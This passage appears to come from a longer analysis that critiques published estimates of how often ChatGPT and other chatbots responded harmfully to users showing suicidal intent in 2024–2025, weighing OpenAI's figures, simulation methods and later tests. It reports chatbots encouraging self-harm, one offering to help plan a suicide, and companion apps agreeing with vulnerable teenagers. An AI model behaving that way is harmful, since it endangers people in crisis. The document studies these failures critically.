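The 60% rate for GPT-4o is much less well supported, although it accounts for all of the estimated harm in 2024 and about four-fifths in 2025. OpenAI's text gives no percentage for GPT-4o, and Mengesha and colleagues note that they had to interpret charts and relative changes. OpenAI does say that clinicians who compared responses to 630 difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If the new model's rate was 8%, GPT-4o's would be about 17%. This calculation combines two tests with different graders, so 17% isn't reliable either, but it is far below 60%.

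A rough check is possible for newer models. OpenAI estimated that 50 in every 100,000 messages (0.05%) contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, and its later study of GPT-5.4 in real use found 3.7 breaches of the self-harm policy per 100,000 turns. If both figures applied at the same time, at most about 7% of the messages with such signs would have received a response that broke the policy, which is close to the 8% assumed for late 2025. But GPT-5.4 failed on only 1.3% of difficult self-harm prompts, and it should not do worse on ordinary conversations. Some of the 3.7 breaches are therefore probably false alarms or come from conversations without any sign of suicidal thinking.

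It's also unclear how well OpenAI's standard matches the question. A sympathetic response that left out a crisis helpline might fall short of the standard without encouraging self-harm. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was acceptable. Some models also become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, so the tests don't fully represent the best-known cases, in which conversations ran to thousands of messages.

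### Stretching one figure over two years and every chatbot

OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and the estimate applies it back to January 2024. There may be no earlier measurement. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company's investigators had been looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and missed the scale of disturbing conversations. If the true share in 2024 was above 0.25%, the total number of bad conversations fell in 2025 instead of rising. The fraction of relevant conversations that were bad would stay the same, because a higher 2024 share would multiply both counts equally.

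The figure is uncertain even for the month OpenAI published it. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially, and that it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful share of real cases. If 0.05% of users really had such conversations and the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, the estimate would be 0.15%.

The 0.15% could also be too low for this question. It covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the question covers anyone who seeks support about self-harm. It also counts a person once a week, however many such conversations they have. A broader question about mental health support would give a much larger exposure. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of American adults under 50 said they used AI tools at least weekly for such support.

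Applying ChatGPT's figures to other chatbots adds another error, which grew over the two years as ChatGPT's share of the traffic fell. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. Companion apps such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users, so they could have both more of these conversations and worse responses. An average over all ages and products could improve while things got worse for teenagers, the group people are most concerned about because most of the prominent suicide cases involve them.

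### What would reverse the trend

An error that stays the same in both years cancels out of the trend, as a constant recording probability does. If the tests overstate bad responses tenfold, the true shares are 6% and 3.3%, but their ratio is still 0.56. Other errors don't cancel, and the figures below assume that the number of users grew steadily through 2025.

| Assumption | Bad conversations, 2024 | Bad conversations, 2025 | Bad share in 2025 relative to 2024 |
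|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.4 million | 4 million | 0.56 |
| Bad responses a tenth as common in both years | 240,000 | 400,000 | 0.56 |
| Only 0.05% of users had relevant conversations in 2024 | 0.8 million | 4 million | 0.56 |
| Other companies' chatbots stayed at 60% | 2.4 million | 5.1 million | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o's bad share was 17% | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 0.85 |
| Bad share was 30% in 2024 and rose to 60% in January 2025 | 1.2 million | 4 million | 1.11 |

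Only the last assumption reverses the trend, and it is plausible. According to Khaleej Times, a series of updates in 2025 made ChatGPT act more like a friend and confidant, and it offered to help users talk to spirits and plan a suicide. If those updates also made its responses to suicidal users worse, the share of bad responses could have been well below the early 2025 level in 2024. If the 2025 figures are right, the trend reverses if the 2024 share was below about 33%. The researchers also had no data on the models that ChatGPT used before GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024.

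The trend would also reverse if GPT-4o's share was below about 12% in both years, because the first version of GPT-5, at 20%, would then have been worse than GPT-4o. That seems less likely because OpenAI's clinicians found improvements over GPT-4o, though they judged the later version of GPT-5.

### A 58.6% chance of improvement?

Mengesha and colleagues ran their estimates through the simulation described in the previous section. They allowed the harm totals to be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction and the exposure totals by a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", their term for growing use with falling harm per use. It gave 9.8% to "escalating", where harm per use rises and use does not fall, and 31.6% to "unclassifiable".

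The researchers adjusted these weights, so they don't match the shares of simulation draws. Harm per conversation fell in about 82% of the draws, rose in about 14% and barely changed in the rest. The method subtracts the 14% from the 82%, splits the remaining 68% between falling and rising harm in proportion to their draws, and labels everything else unclassifiable. The researchers did this as a precaution, so that a near-tie wouldn't look like a finding, but a reader who takes 58.6% as the chance that chatbots improved will understate what the simulation found.

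The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. If the estimated number of users is 30% too high, both totals are 30% too high and the ratio doesn't change. If the simulation let the two totals share this error and kept the same uncertainty factors, the adjusted weight on improvement would rise to about 80%.

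That would still be too confident if the factor of 2 is too small. It may well be, since lowering GPT-4o's share from 60% to 17% changes the 2024 total by a factor of 3.6.

### Figures since then

OpenAI's newer publications don't fill the gap. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in tests where the warning signs were spread over several conversations. Both are relative gains on difficult cases, and they can't be turned into failure rates without the starting rate of safe responses. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, which would cut failures by three-quarters, or from 20% to 30%, which would cut them by an eighth.

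In October 2026 OpenAI reported that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These figures could help to estimate teenagers' exposure, but time spent is a poor stand-in for the number of conversations about self-harm.

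An outside test, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, appeared the same month. Its testers talked explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent account received an alert. If there were 13 accounts and each was an independent trial, the chance of an alert in that situation would be below about 21%, with 95% confidence. The missing alerts are strong evidence of a fault in the alerts on new accounts, but they don't measure how often ChatGPT responds badly to teenagers in ordinary use.

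OpenAI could resolve the largest uncertainty with a fairly small study. It could draw a random sample of the conversations its system flags for suicidal intent, replay them through GPT-4o and a current model, and have clinicians grade the responses without knowing which model produced them. A hundred correctly flagged conversations would be enough to distinguish a failure rate of 60% from one of 17%.
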